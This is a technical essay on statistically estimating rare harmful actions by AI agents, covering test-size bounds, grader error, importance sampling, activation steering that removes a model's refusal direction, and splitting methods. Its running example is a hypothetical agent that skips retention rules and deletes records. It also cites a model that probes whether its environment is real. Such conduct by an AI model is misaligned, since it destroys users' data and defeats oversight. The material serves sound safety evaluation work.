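Few assessors can honestly write down a complete prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. The assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate meets some ambitious goal $\epsilon$. The method then searches all priors consistent with that statement for the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. When testing produces no failures, the worst prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the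 required bound $b$. Each harmless run then shifts the odds only slightly, and reaching confidence $c$ takes about

$$N \approx \frac{1}{b-\epsilon}\,\ln\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

runs. For a bound of one in a million and a goal a hundred times stricter, an assessor who is 90% sure of the goal needs about 750,000 harmless runs for 95% confidence. One who is only 10% sure needs 5.2 million. The rule of three's three million lies in between. No amount of testing, on these terms, supports a bound stricter than the goal, since the assessor expressed no belief about rates below it.

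For conventional software, a simple safety mechanism that engineers can verify separately may justify being 90% sure beforehand. The storage company could remove the agent's permission to delete that folder, and its confidence would then rest on the permission system. It is much harder to say what would justify such confidence in the policy itself.

### Aircraft and driverless cars

Engineers met these limits long before language models. The usual requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) calculates how much testing it would take to check a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. That probability implies a mean time to failure of ten billion hours, so a single copy on test would run for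 an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that act rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives $K$ inputs an hour, each test takes $R$ hours, and the permitted failure probability over $t$ hours is $P$, the expected time to see a failure is about $RKt/P$. With tests lasting a tenth of a second, that time is a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that receives an input a month. Butler and Finelli thought the exception was of little use for flight control, but the storage agent fits it fairly well. The agent makes the decision 35 times a year, and the company can run a thousand simulated copies at once. If each rerun takes five minutes, those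 copies can complete a million reruns in about three and a half days.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars must drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, because $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

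One reply is to use more cars. The software researcher Derek Jones pointed out on a mailing list that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow a mass fleet in the first place, so nobody could use one to find out. Jones's reply is stronger for an agent in simulation, because 100,000 simulated copies endanger no one.

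Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of harmless runs needed. Zhao and colleagues redid the 275-million-mile calculation and got 69 million miles for an assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and 476 million for one who is 10% sure.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the smaller of the 2016 figures. That figure, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, assumed one unchanging car and no deaths, whereas Waymo's total spans many software versions. Waymo still considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result on deaths. It can show a 95% reduction in crashes with serious injury or worse, compared with human drivers in the same areas, because such crashes are more frequent than fatal ones. A tester of agents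 could similarly count attempts to delete any folder at all, but would then have to argue that the rates of these attempts and of the disastrous ones are correlated.

Updates are a harder problem for language models than for cars, because developers replace the models every few months. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that gets new software after completing its 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the car needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the car needs 170 million, more than it needed with the original software, because the assessor no longer has any direct confidence that the new version meets the goal.

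Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their paper after about twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then instead about whether the test equipment and the method for deciding whether a run has failed can be trusted.

### Many runs of a few situations

All of these formulas assume independent runs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who doubts this assumption, using a model in which a failure can make another failure more likely on the next run. Suppose a system fails in 2% of runs overall, but in 90% of runs that follow a failure. Its failures come in long streaks with long gaps between them, so it gets through 150 runs without a failure 72% of the time, compared with 5% if the runs were independent.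 Salako and Zhao show that seeing a few failures can leave an assessor more confident in the system than seeing none, because isolated failures are evidence against streaks, while a perfect record fits both a reliable system and one that hasn't yet had its first streak of failures.

Runs can depend on one another if the agent's memory persists between them or if nobody resets the simulated file system. Reruns from a saved context with everything reset are independent, because each uses fresh random numbers. But they all share that one context, so they are no longer independent when someone uses them to draw conclusions about the agent's errands in general.

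Suppose the company tests ten storage scenarios with 100 runs each. The agent deletes nothing in nine of them and deletes the records 20 times in the tenth. The average rate is 2%, and the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. That treats the 20 deletions as separate pieces of evidence, although all of them come from one scenario that the company happened to include. The clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each scenario before squaring them. With $m$ scenarios, $N$ runs in total, $y_{ci}$ equal to 1 if run $i$ of scenario $c$ contains the target action and 0 if not, and $\bar{y}$ the overall average,

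$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\frac{m}{m-1}\sum_{c=1}^{m}\left(\sum_{i}(y_{ci}-\bar{y})\right)^2}.$$

Each of the nine clean scenarios has a total deviation of $-2$, and the tenth has $+18$. The squares sum to 360, and correcting for having only ten scenarios raises this to 400. The square root of 400 is 20, so the standard error is $20/1000$, or 2 percentage points. The thousand runs therefore estimate the average as precisely as 49 independent runs would.

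A common shortcut expresses this as an effective number of runs. If every scenario has $n$ runs and $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0$, every run counts as a separate observation. With $\rho = 1$, all runs of the same scenario turn out the same way, so only the number of scenarios counts.

If no run contains a deletion, the clustered formula gives zero, as the ordinary one does, and $\rho$ cannot be estimated. The company can still calculate the bound at the two extremes. If the scenarios are all alike, 1,000 harmless runs bound the rate at 0.3%. If the agent either always or never deletes in a given scenario, the runs amount to only ten observations, and the bound is 26%. A thousand different scenarios with one run each would give 0.3% in both cases. For an average over errands, a new scenario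 is therefore always at least as informative as another run of an old one, provided that the company draws its scenarios from the errands it actually has. The pessimistic extreme deserves some weight for language models, because Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that rewording a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude.

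### When the grader is wrong

A program that checks whether the storage agent called the tool with the mode set to "delete" almost never makes a mistake. But if the company wants to know how often the agent misleads its user about what it deleted, it needs a reader to judge each transcript, and for a million transcripts it will use a language model.

If the true rate is one in 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000, a million runs will contain about 10 real cases and produce about 1,000 false alarms. Even if the grader catches every real case, 99% of the runs it flags are harmless, and the apparent rate is about a hundred times the true rate.

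In principle the company could subtract the false alarms. If the grader catches a fraction $s$ of real cases and flags a fraction $f$ of harmless runs, the share it flags is $r = sp + f(1-p)$, so

$$p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

But the number of flagged runs varies by chance by about 32 from one batch of a million to the next, and the company is looking for 10. It would also have to know $f$ precisely, since a 1% error in $f$ changes the expected number of false alarms by 10. Measuring $f$ to within 1% takes about 10,000 false alarms, which requires ten million runs that the company already knows are harmless.

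A second stage of review works better, with the company sending only the roughly 1,010 flagged runs to a slower, more accurate grader. At five minutes each, a person could read them all in 84 hours, whereas reading the full million would take more than 80,000. If the second grader wrongly confirms one false alarm in a hundred, 10 false cases remain beside the 10 real ones, and a third reading of those 20 takes little time.

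The arithmetic assumes that the two graders make unrelated mistakes. A transcript that the first grader misjudged is probably confusing, so a second language model with similar training may misjudge it too. A person, or a program that compares the agent's report with the list of files it deleted, is a more useful second check than another similar model.

Reviewing the flagged runs cannot find cases that the first grader missed. If the grader misses three of the ten real cases, those three are among some 999,000 unflagged runs that nobody would otherwise look at again. If the company reads 10,000 of these at random, it should expect to find 0.03 missed cases, so it will probably find none. By the rule of three, finding none shows only that fewer than about three in 10,000 unflagged runs are real cases, and that limit is thirty times the rate the company set out to measure.

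The company can reduce the problem by having the first grader flag more borderline transcripts, accepting several thousand false alarms, and letting the second stage remove them. It can also plant transcripts that contain the target action and see how many the grader flags. If the grader flags all of 100 planted transcripts, the rule of three puts its miss rate below about 3%. But people write planted transcripts so that the action is recognisable, and the agent's real deceptions may be subtler.

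Misses also weaken the bound from a clean test. If the grader catches a fraction $s$ of real cases and flags nothing in $N$ runs, the upper bound is $3/(sN)$, so a grader that misses half of the real cases doubles the bound. A grader that cannot recognise the action at all reports a clean test whatever the agent does. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that the rate is below some bound, and gives a 1% chance that the grader cannot recognise the action. The assessor's confidence that the rate is below the bound then never rises above about 99%, however many harmless runs follow. Littlewood and Strigini had this kind of limit in mind in 2011.

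## Importance sampling: making the rare action common and correcting for it

When the target action is rare, almost every run in a direct test is harmless and adds little to the estimate. *Importance sampling* draws the rollouts from an altered policy, called the *proposal*, that takes the action more often, and then corrects for the change. If a deletion is 25,000 times as probable under the proposal as under the original policy, each time it occurs it counts as 1/25,000 of a deletion.

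Let $p(y)$ be the probability of rollout $y$ under the original policy and $q(y)$ its probability under the proposal. As before, $\Phi(y)$ is 1 if the rollout contains the target action and 0 if not. Multiplying and dividing by $q(y)$ changes nothing, so

$$\mu = \sum_y p(y)\,\Phi(y) = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,\Phi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[w(y)\,\Phi(y)\right], \qquad w(y) = \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

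The ratio $w(y)$ is the rollout's *importance weight*. A tester runs the proposal $N$ times and calculates

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(y_i)\,\Phi(y_i).$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test is exactly $\mu$, as long as the proposal can produce every harmful rollout that the original policy can. The choice of proposal still affects how widely individual estimates scatter around $\mu$.

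Suppose the developer has retrained the storage agent. It now skips the company's retention rules in only 1% of runs, and when it skips them it chooses "delete" with probability 0.1%. The probability of deletion is $0.01 \times 0.001$, or one in 100,000. A tester builds a proposal that makes each of these two choices with probability 0.5 and otherwise behaves like the agent. A quarter of its runs end in deletion, and each deletion has weight

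$$\frac{0.01}{0.5} \times \frac{0.001}{0.5} = 0.00004.$$

A thousand runs should contain about 250 deletions, and $250 \times 0.00004 / 1000$ is 0.00001, the right answer. All the deletions have the same weight, so the only error comes from their number:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.25}{1000 \times 0.25}} \approx 5.5\%.$$

Direct sampling would need about 33 million runs for the same precision. If a run takes five minutes and the company can run a thousand simulated copies at once, the importance-sampling test takes five minutes and the direct test takes almost four months.

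### The proposal nobody can sample from

A proposal that always skipped the rules and always chose "delete" would do better still. Every run would be a deletion with weight 0.00001, and a single run would give the exact answer. In general the ideal proposal is

$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,\Phi(y)}{\mu},$$

which is the original policy restricted to harmful rollouts, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Every weight then equals $\mu$ and the estimate has no variance. Unfortunately the formula contains $\mu$, the number the tester is looking for. One could sample from $q^*$ by running the original policy and discarding the harmless rollouts, but that is direct sampling again.

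Building $q^*$ one token at a time leads back to the same problem. The tester would multiply each token's probability by the factor by which that token changes the chance that the run ends in the target action. Before the first token, that chance is $\mu$ itself. Yang and colleagues point out that calculating this chance means summing over every possible continuation. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so even ten tokens can form about $10^{47}$ sequences.

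The storage example avoids the difficulty only because both probabilities are known. If skipping the rules and choosing "delete" were the only way to lose the records, the tester could multiply the two probabilities instead of sampling. Sampling is necessary because a real agent can reach the same deletion in more ways than anyone can list, yet the tester builds the proposal around the ways already known.

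### A route that the proposal misses

Suppose that in another 5 out of 100,000 runs, the agent reads the retention rules and then writes a clean-up script that erases the records folder anyway. This raises the true rate of deletion to 6 in 100,000. The tester doesn't know about the script and uses the same proposal as before. Under that proposal, the agent reads the rules in half of its runs instead of 99%, so it writes the script about once in 40,000 runs.

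In 97.5% of thousand-run tests, the script never appears. The tester sees about 250 deletions with identical weights and reports a rate of 1 in 100,000, give or take 5.5%, when the true rate is six times as high. In most of the remaining tests, the script appears once, with a weight of 1.98, and the estimate is about 1 in 500, which is 33 times too high. The average over all tests is correct, but almost no individual test gives an estimate close to the true rate.

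A direct test of 1,000 runs would probably find no deletions, and the tester would report an upper bound of 0.3%, which is loose but correct. Importance sampling here produces a precise number that is wrong, and repeating the test will usually produce the same number.

The standard warning sign is the *effective sample size*. Over the sampled deletions, it is

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

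The effective sample size equals the number of deletions if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the others. In the typical test above, where the script doesn't appear, it is 250 out of 250, the best possible value. If the script does appear, it falls to about 1. The effective sample size can therefore reveal problems only with routes that have already appeared in the sample.

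Another common check is whether the weights of all rollouts, including harmless ones, average about 1. A missed route lowers that average by only the route's probability, here 0.00005, which is too small to detect against chance variation of about 0.03 over 1,000 runs.

Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts, which shows why the problem is hard to detect:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

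Here $r$ is the share of the proposal's runs that contain the target action, which the tester can observe, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the mix of harmful rollouts under the proposal departs from the mix under the original policy. Without the script, $\chi^2$ is zero and the formula gives the 5.5% error. With the script, $\chi^2$ is about 6,900, and the thousand runs are only as informative as about 600 direct ones. But the tester has to estimate $\chi^2$ from the rollouts that appeared, and this sample is missing the rollouts that contribute most to it.

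Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found this failure in practice by comparing estimates with direct counts. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B to write more secure code. To build a proposal, they compared the model's token probabilities before and after some of this training, then shifted them in the opposite direction until insecure code became common. When the task was to write a short expression, which could go wrong in only one way, typical estimates were within a factor of about 1.4 of the direct count. Complete functions can go wrong in several ways, and for these, importance sampling failed badly on three of the 12 rates tested. For two of them, the estimates were between 1% and 6% of the direct count. For the third, one estimate was 11 times too high because the sample happened to include a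 single failure with a large weight.

One of these functions had to convert a data file to another format. Training taught the model to use a safe loading function, so reversing that training made the unsafe function more common. But in the direct counts from the more heavily trained versions, every program that failed the security test used the safe function and failed because it didn't catch an error. None of these programs appeared among the proposal's failures at one stage of training, and only 12% of them did at a later stage. Reichherzer and colleagues could calculate that share only because they had the direct counts, which a tester who needs importance sampling won't have.

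Moving the proposal further from the original model can make estimates worse. A separate test on 35 rates did this in steps. At a fairly strong setting, the median error was a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At the previous setting, a single sequence had supplied 99.1% of the estimate for that rate, and the new sample did not include it.

They also use the same runs in another way. Let $\alpha$ measure how far the proposal goes along the line from the more secure version of the model to the less secure one and beyond. The logarithm of the failure rate often follows a nearly straight line in $\alpha$, and the token probabilities of the sampled failures give the slope of that line at the point sampled. If the rate is $\hat{P}_*$ at $\alpha_*$ and the slope is $\hat{s}$, the estimated rate at another point $\beta$ is

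$$\hat{P}(\beta) = \hat{P}_*\, e^{(\beta - \alpha_*)\hat{s}}.$$

Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. On the three rates where importance sampling went badly wrong, the extrapolation gave 1.31, 0.86 and 0.12 times the count. However, the line may not stay straight all the way to the original model, and importance sampling was usually more accurate where the proposal did produce nearly all the kinds of failure. Because the two methods fail for different reasons, comparing them can reveal errors. On one of the rates they disagreed by a factor of 100, which would have warned a tester with no direct count that at least one estimate was wrong.

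### Why long runs are harder

A rollout's weight is a product with one factor for every token that the model generates:

$$w(y) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{p(y_\ell \mid y_{1:\ell-1})}{q(y_\ell \mid y_{1:\ell-1})}.$$

Under the proposal each factor averages 1, and so does the product. The average of the squared weight, which determines the variance, behaves differently. If the squared factor averages 1.01 at every step, then after 1,000 steps the squared weight averages

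$$1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000.$$

A squared factor of 1.01 is a very small change. Moving an evenly balanced choice from 50% to 55% is enough to produce it.

Suppose the storage proposal has this side effect at 1,000 points unrelated to deletion. A quarter of its runs still end in deletion, but the estimate now needs about 28 million runs to reach a 5.5% error, almost as many as direct sampling. The estimate also tends to be too low, because more than half of the deletions have less than 1% of their previous weight, and a small sample will usually miss the few with enormous weights.

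A long rerun is not a problem by itself, because any token whose probabilities the proposal leaves unchanged contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the importance weight. The prefix contributes no factors, since both policies start from the same text. A good proposal therefore changes the probabilities of only the few choices that matter, which is difficult when nobody knows in advance which choices those are.

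The research model in Anthropic's investigation spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether its surroundings were real. To keep the inflation below a factor of ten over that many tokens, the average squared factor per token would have to stay below 1.00005. That would allow the probabilities in an evenly balanced choice to shift by about a third of a percentage point.

### When the simulator drops out of the weight

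An agent's rollout also contains the results of its tool calls. Let $h_t$ be everything in the context before step $t$, $a_t$ the agent's action, $o_t$ the tool's reply and $S$ the simulator that produces the replies. If the original policy $\pi$ and the proposal $\pi_q$ both run in the same simulator, the weight is

$$\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, S(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)}{\pi_q(a_t \mid h_t)\, S(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_q(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

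The simulator's probabilities are often unknown, but they cancel, so the tester doesn't need them. Angell and colleagues' proposed formula for multi-turn conversations relies on the same cancellation, with a simulated user in place of the tools, but they have not tested it.

The cancellation fails if the tester also changes the simulator. Suppose the simulated storage service returns an error in 1% of runs, and the agent is more likely to delete things after an error. A tester who raises the error rate to 50% will see more deletions, but must multiply the weight of each run by 0.02 if it had an error and by 1.98 if it didn't. Without this correction, deletions that follow an error count 50 times too much. When another language model generates the tool results, as in Anthropic's reruns, changing that model's instructions also changes the simulator. The tester then needs the token probabilities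 of both that model and the agent.

The weight should also account for the sampling settings. With the top-p cut-off of 0.95 mentioned earlier, the deployed agent would never choose "delete", so the correct weight for a deletion is zero. A tester who calculates weights from the model's unmodified probabilities would report a one-in-100,000 chance of an action the deployed agent cannot take.

### Steering a model towards harmful answers

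Angell and colleagues first measured how often supposedly safe models give harmful answers if someone keeps asking. They took 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without tricks to get around the models' training, and drew 10,000 answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always picked the most probable token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 random draws. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

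These shares may be too high, because a language model graded the answers. With one false alarm per 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests that never receive a harmful answer would still appear to have received one.

Importance sampling does not remove false alarms, since it estimates how often the grader would flag the original policy, rightly or wrongly. It can even make a false alarm distort the estimate more, because harmless rollouts often have large weights. In the storage example, one false alarm on a run where the agent read the rules would add about 200 times the one-in-100,000 rate to the estimate. But there are far fewer runs to grade, and a person could read all 250 flagged runs in about 21 hours.

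To build a proposal, Angell and colleagues use *activation steering*, which alters the numbers that a model passes between its layers, called activations. They average the activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and take the difference as the direction associated with refusing. If $r$ is that direction, scaled to length one, they replace each activation $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \lambda\, r\,(r^{\top} h).$$

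At $\lambda = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\lambda = 1$ the component associated with refusing disappears. A larger $\lambda$ produces harmful answers more often, but they resemble the original model's harmful answers less, so the importance weights vary more.

They use two other adjustments to keep the proposal close to the original. One is to average the steered model's probabilities with the original's at each token, giving the original a share $\alpha$. Each token's factor in the weight then cannot exceed $1/\alpha$, but the factors multiply, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ ten tokens can still produce a weight of 1,024. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) instead describes mixing whole texts from several distributions. If one of those distributions is the original model with share $\alpha$, the weight of the whole text cannot exceed $1/\alpha$. This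 guards against enormous overestimates but does not help the sampler find routes to the action that it has missed.

The other adjustment is switching, in which the steered model writes only the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest, so every later factor in the importance weight is exactly 1. This suits harmful requests, where the opening words often determine whether the model refuses, but an agent may make its decisive choice thousands of tokens into a run.

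An automatic search, the cross-entropy method, picks the strength of steering, the share of mixing and the switching point. The tester draws answers under many random combinations of settings, grades them, and gives each harmful answer its importance weight. The search then selects the combination $\phi$ that minimises

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(y_i)\,\Phi(y_i)\,\log q_\phi(y_i),$$

that is, the one under which the weighted harmful answers are most probable. The weights matter because without them the search would favour whatever harmful answers are easiest to provoke, even if the original model would hardly ever give them. But the search learns only from answers that appeared in the trial draws. When Reichherzer and colleagues cut these draws from 32 to 16 per setting in an experiment with the same search, two trials missed an important kind of failure. The error that 95% of estimates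 stayed within rose from a factor of 1.84 to 4.52.

With a proposal chosen this way, Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their direct counts used 10,000 draws, which is too few to check probabilities much lower than one in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion. Nobody has verified those, and if the proposal missed a route to the action, the estimate would be misleadingly low.

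They then had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" was about one in a million. For a rewording that asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", it was 19%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates favours overestimates, so Angell and colleagues checked the worst rewordings by direct sampling on a subset of 100 requests. With 100 draws each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the rewordings. (According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Wu and Hilton introduced a version of importance sampling that searches over inputs instead of outputs.)

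### Training the proposal

The search needs harmful answers to learn from, and if the target action has a probability of one in a billion there won't be any. Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, trains the proposal without them. The proposal begins as a copy of the original model, and training then changes its weights. In each of 300 rounds, the program draws 128 rollouts from the current proposal and adjusts it to increase

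$$S - \lambda R.$$

$S$ is a score that tends to rise as the target action becomes more likely. It has to be smooth because a yes-or-no score, such as whether the agent deleted the records, would be "no" in nearly every early rollout and give the training no direction. $R$ penalises the proposal for departing from the original model by summing the divergence between their next-token probabilities over every step. After each round, the program raises $\lambda$ if the effective sample size is too low and lowers it otherwise. After the last round, it freezes the proposal, draws new rollouts and applies the ordinary estimator.

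The choice of $S$ largely determines which routes the proposal covers. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that first gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive command. A score that rewards the command alone also encourages attempts without the permissions, which wastes some samples but does little harm. Too narrow a score is worse, because the penalty cannot restore routes the score leaves out. For the storage agent, rewarding the word "delete" in the tool call would miss the clean-up script, while rewarding any command that removes files would cover both routes.

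Testing such a method requires events whose true probability is known. Yang and colleagues mostly asked whether a particular token appears when a model continues "Once upon a time" or tells a story. They calculated the true probability by running ordinary rollouts and adding up, at each step, the probability that the token comes next, stopping once it appeared. Every rollout then contributes to the estimate, and about a million were enough to estimate a probability of 4 in a billion to within 1%. Direct counting would need about 100 billion rollouts to estimate a one-in-a-billion event to within 10%.

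The tests covered 319 events, the rarest with a probability of about one in a billion. For tokens with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, in 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 rollouts for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth, while direct sampling needed 92 million. Including training, the proposal needed 37 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with more than 24 days for direct sampling. For events this rare, the proposal reduced computing time by an average factor of more than 800 at each output length tested.

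A tolerance of a factor of ten is loose for a company that needs to know whether to expect a deletion every century or every millennium. The savings also shrink quickly for other kinds of event. When three particular words had to appear in any order, the largest saving was a factor of 11, for an event with a probability of about 4 in a million. The proposal there has to cover every order, much as a proposal for the storage agent would have to cover every way of losing the records. For common events, training the proposal takes more computation than it saves. For an event with a probability of 0.26%, direct sampling needed about 59 times less computation.

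Dorman and colleagues use a method that doesn't train a proposal. Their program cuts a finished text at a random point, regenerates the rest, and keeps the new version with a probability that depends on a score. Repeating this leads gradually towards unusual texts, and the weights depend only on the scores because the original model's token probabilities cancel out. They demonstrated the method on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, by estimating how often its text is very hard to read. Yang and colleagues tried it on five of their own events, giving it somewhat more computing time than their own method used. It did well on the two most common events, but never produced any of the three with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

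### From short texts to agents with tools

The methods differ in how much access to the model they require.

| Method | What the tester needs | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | The ability to run the policy | Agents of any length |
| Angell and colleagues | The model's weights, plus examples of the behaviour or of requests for it | Single answers from models without a reasoning stage |
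| Yang and colleagues | The weights, the ability to train them, and a smooth score | Outputs of 10 to 50 tokens |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | All token probabilities from two versions of the model | Code of up to 160 tokens |
| Dorman and colleagues | The ability to regenerate text from any point, and a score | Children's stories from a tiny model |

A developer has all of this for its own models. A company that rents its agent may receive only text, which is enough for direct tests but not for calculating importance weights. Angell and colleagues mention prompting as another way to make a model less safe. The company could, for example, tell the agent to free up space as aggressively as possible. To calculate the weights, it would need the probability of each token the agent wrote, with and without that instruction, which some services might provide. But such an instruction shifts the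 probabilities of nearly every token in the run, so the weights would soon vary too much to be useful.

None of these experiments involved an agent that uses tools. Yang and colleagues tested models with up to about 2.6 billion parameters and kept outputs short because checking hundreds of events takes so much computing. Importance sampling is less reliable for agents because they write thousands of tokens and can usually do the same harm in many ways. Measuring the true rate of an agent's rare action also takes a lot of computing, so a tester could not easily tell whether a low estimate was right.

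The methods are more promising for a short stretch of tokens just before a known choice. A call to the storage tool takes a few dozen tokens, about the length that Yang and colleagues tested. If the mode is a single token, the tester doesn't need a proposal. The company can run the original agent up to the point where it fills in the mode, read off the probability of "delete", and average this over all runs, counting zero for those that never reach that point. In the storage example, about ten of 1,000 runs would include the agent skipping the rules, and the relative error would be about 31%. Direct counting would need a million runs to reach the same error. The estimate would still leave out deletions by the clean-up script, because it never fills in the mode.

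Most of the error in this procedure comes from the early choice, since only one run in a hundred skips the rules. Liu and colleagues handle early choices without a separate proposal, by sampling only from the original model and periodically shifting the remaining runs towards partial rollouts that look more likely to end in the target action.

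## Splitting runs that move towards the action

In splitting, the tester divides the path to the target action into stages, pauses the runs at the end of each stage and copies the ones that have got further. The copies continue with fresh random numbers and share the original run's probability equally, so if one run becomes 50, each counts for a fiftieth of it. Because splitting doesn't change the policy, the tester needs no token probabilities, and the runs' weights aren't multiplied by a new factor at every token, as they are in importance sampling.

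Let $A_1, \dots, A_K$ be the stages, where a run can reach each one only through the one before and $A_K$ is the target action. Then

$$\mu = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_K \mid A_{K-1}).$$

Imagine a version of the storage agent that deletes the records only if it skips the retention rules, then lists the records folder as rubbish, then chooses "delete" without asking anyone. If each step has probability 0.02 given the one before, the probability of deletion is $0.02^3$, or 8 in a million. The tester starts 1,000 runs, and about 20 of them skip the rules. Copies of those 20 make up the next batch of 1,000, in which about 20 list the folder, and copies of these make up the third. With $N$ runs per stage and stage probabilities $p_k$, the relative error is about

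$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{1-p_k}{N p_k}} = \sqrt{3 \times \frac{0.98}{20}} \approx 38\%.$$

In 3,000 direct runs, the expected number of deletions would be 0.024. Direct sampling would need about 850,000 runs to match the 38%.

The calculation is idealised, because it treats all 20 survivors of a stage as equally likely to reach the next one. If only one in 20 of the runs that skip the rules is in a state that can lead to listing the folder, and those runs list it 40% of the time, the stage still has probability 2%. But there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 survivors is in that state, and then the estimate is zero however many copies the tester makes.

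*Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026), which uses splitting on a problem in statistics, traces the method to Kahn and Harris in 1951. In its simplest form, the tester fixes the levels in advance. Adaptive multilevel splitting chooses them as it runs. It scores every sample, sets the next level at, say, the score that the top tenth reach, and replaces the rest with copies of that tenth. A one-in-a-million event then takes about six levels. According to Yang and colleagues, Webb and colleagues used this method in 2019 to estimate how often image-recognition networks violate a safety threshold. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies it to a language model's activations, making small random changes to the copies so that they don't stay identical. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also multiplies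 the probabilities of reaching each level from the one before, but for models whose internals the tester cannot see.

### Weighted Ensemble

Liu and colleagues use a method called Weighted Ensemble on language models. Huber and Kim introduced it in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. Unlike the version above, it keeps some of the runs that have made little progress.

The algorithm starts $N$ runs, each with weight $1/N$, and repeats three steps at fixed checkpoints:

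1. Propagation: the original model extends every partial run to the next checkpoint, and the weights stay the same.
2. Binning: the algorithm sorts the partial runs into groups, called bins, that ideally have similar chances of ending in the target action.
3. Resampling: each occupied bin $b$, with total weight $W_b$, receives $n_b$ places, about the same number for every bin. The algorithm fills each place with a copy of a run from that bin, choosing run $i$ with probability $w_i/W_b$, and gives every copy the weight $W_b/n_b$.

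After the last checkpoint the runs simply finish, and the estimate is the total weight of those that contain the target action.

The retrained storage agent from the previous section skips the rules in 1% of runs, so about 10 out of 1,000 runs skip them, with a combined weight of 0.01. If the two bins are "skipped the rules" and "read the rules", each gets 500 places. A copy that skipped the rules then has weight 0.00002, and a copy that read them has weight 0.00198.

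To see why the estimate is unbiased, let $\psi(x)$ be the probability that a run with prefix $x$ ends in the target action, and let

$$S = \sum_i w_i\,\psi(x_i).$$

At the start every run is empty, so $S$ equals $\mu$. At the end $\psi$ is 1 for runs that contain the action and 0 for the others, so $S$ equals the estimate. Propagation leaves $S$ unchanged on average, because a run's chance of ending in deletion now is the average of its chances after the next few tokens. Resampling leaves it unchanged too, since the expected contribution of the copies in bin $b$ is

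$$n_b \cdot \frac{W_b}{n_b}\sum_{i \in b}\frac{w_i}{W_b}\,\psi(x_i) = \sum_{i \in b} w_i\,\psi(x_i).$$

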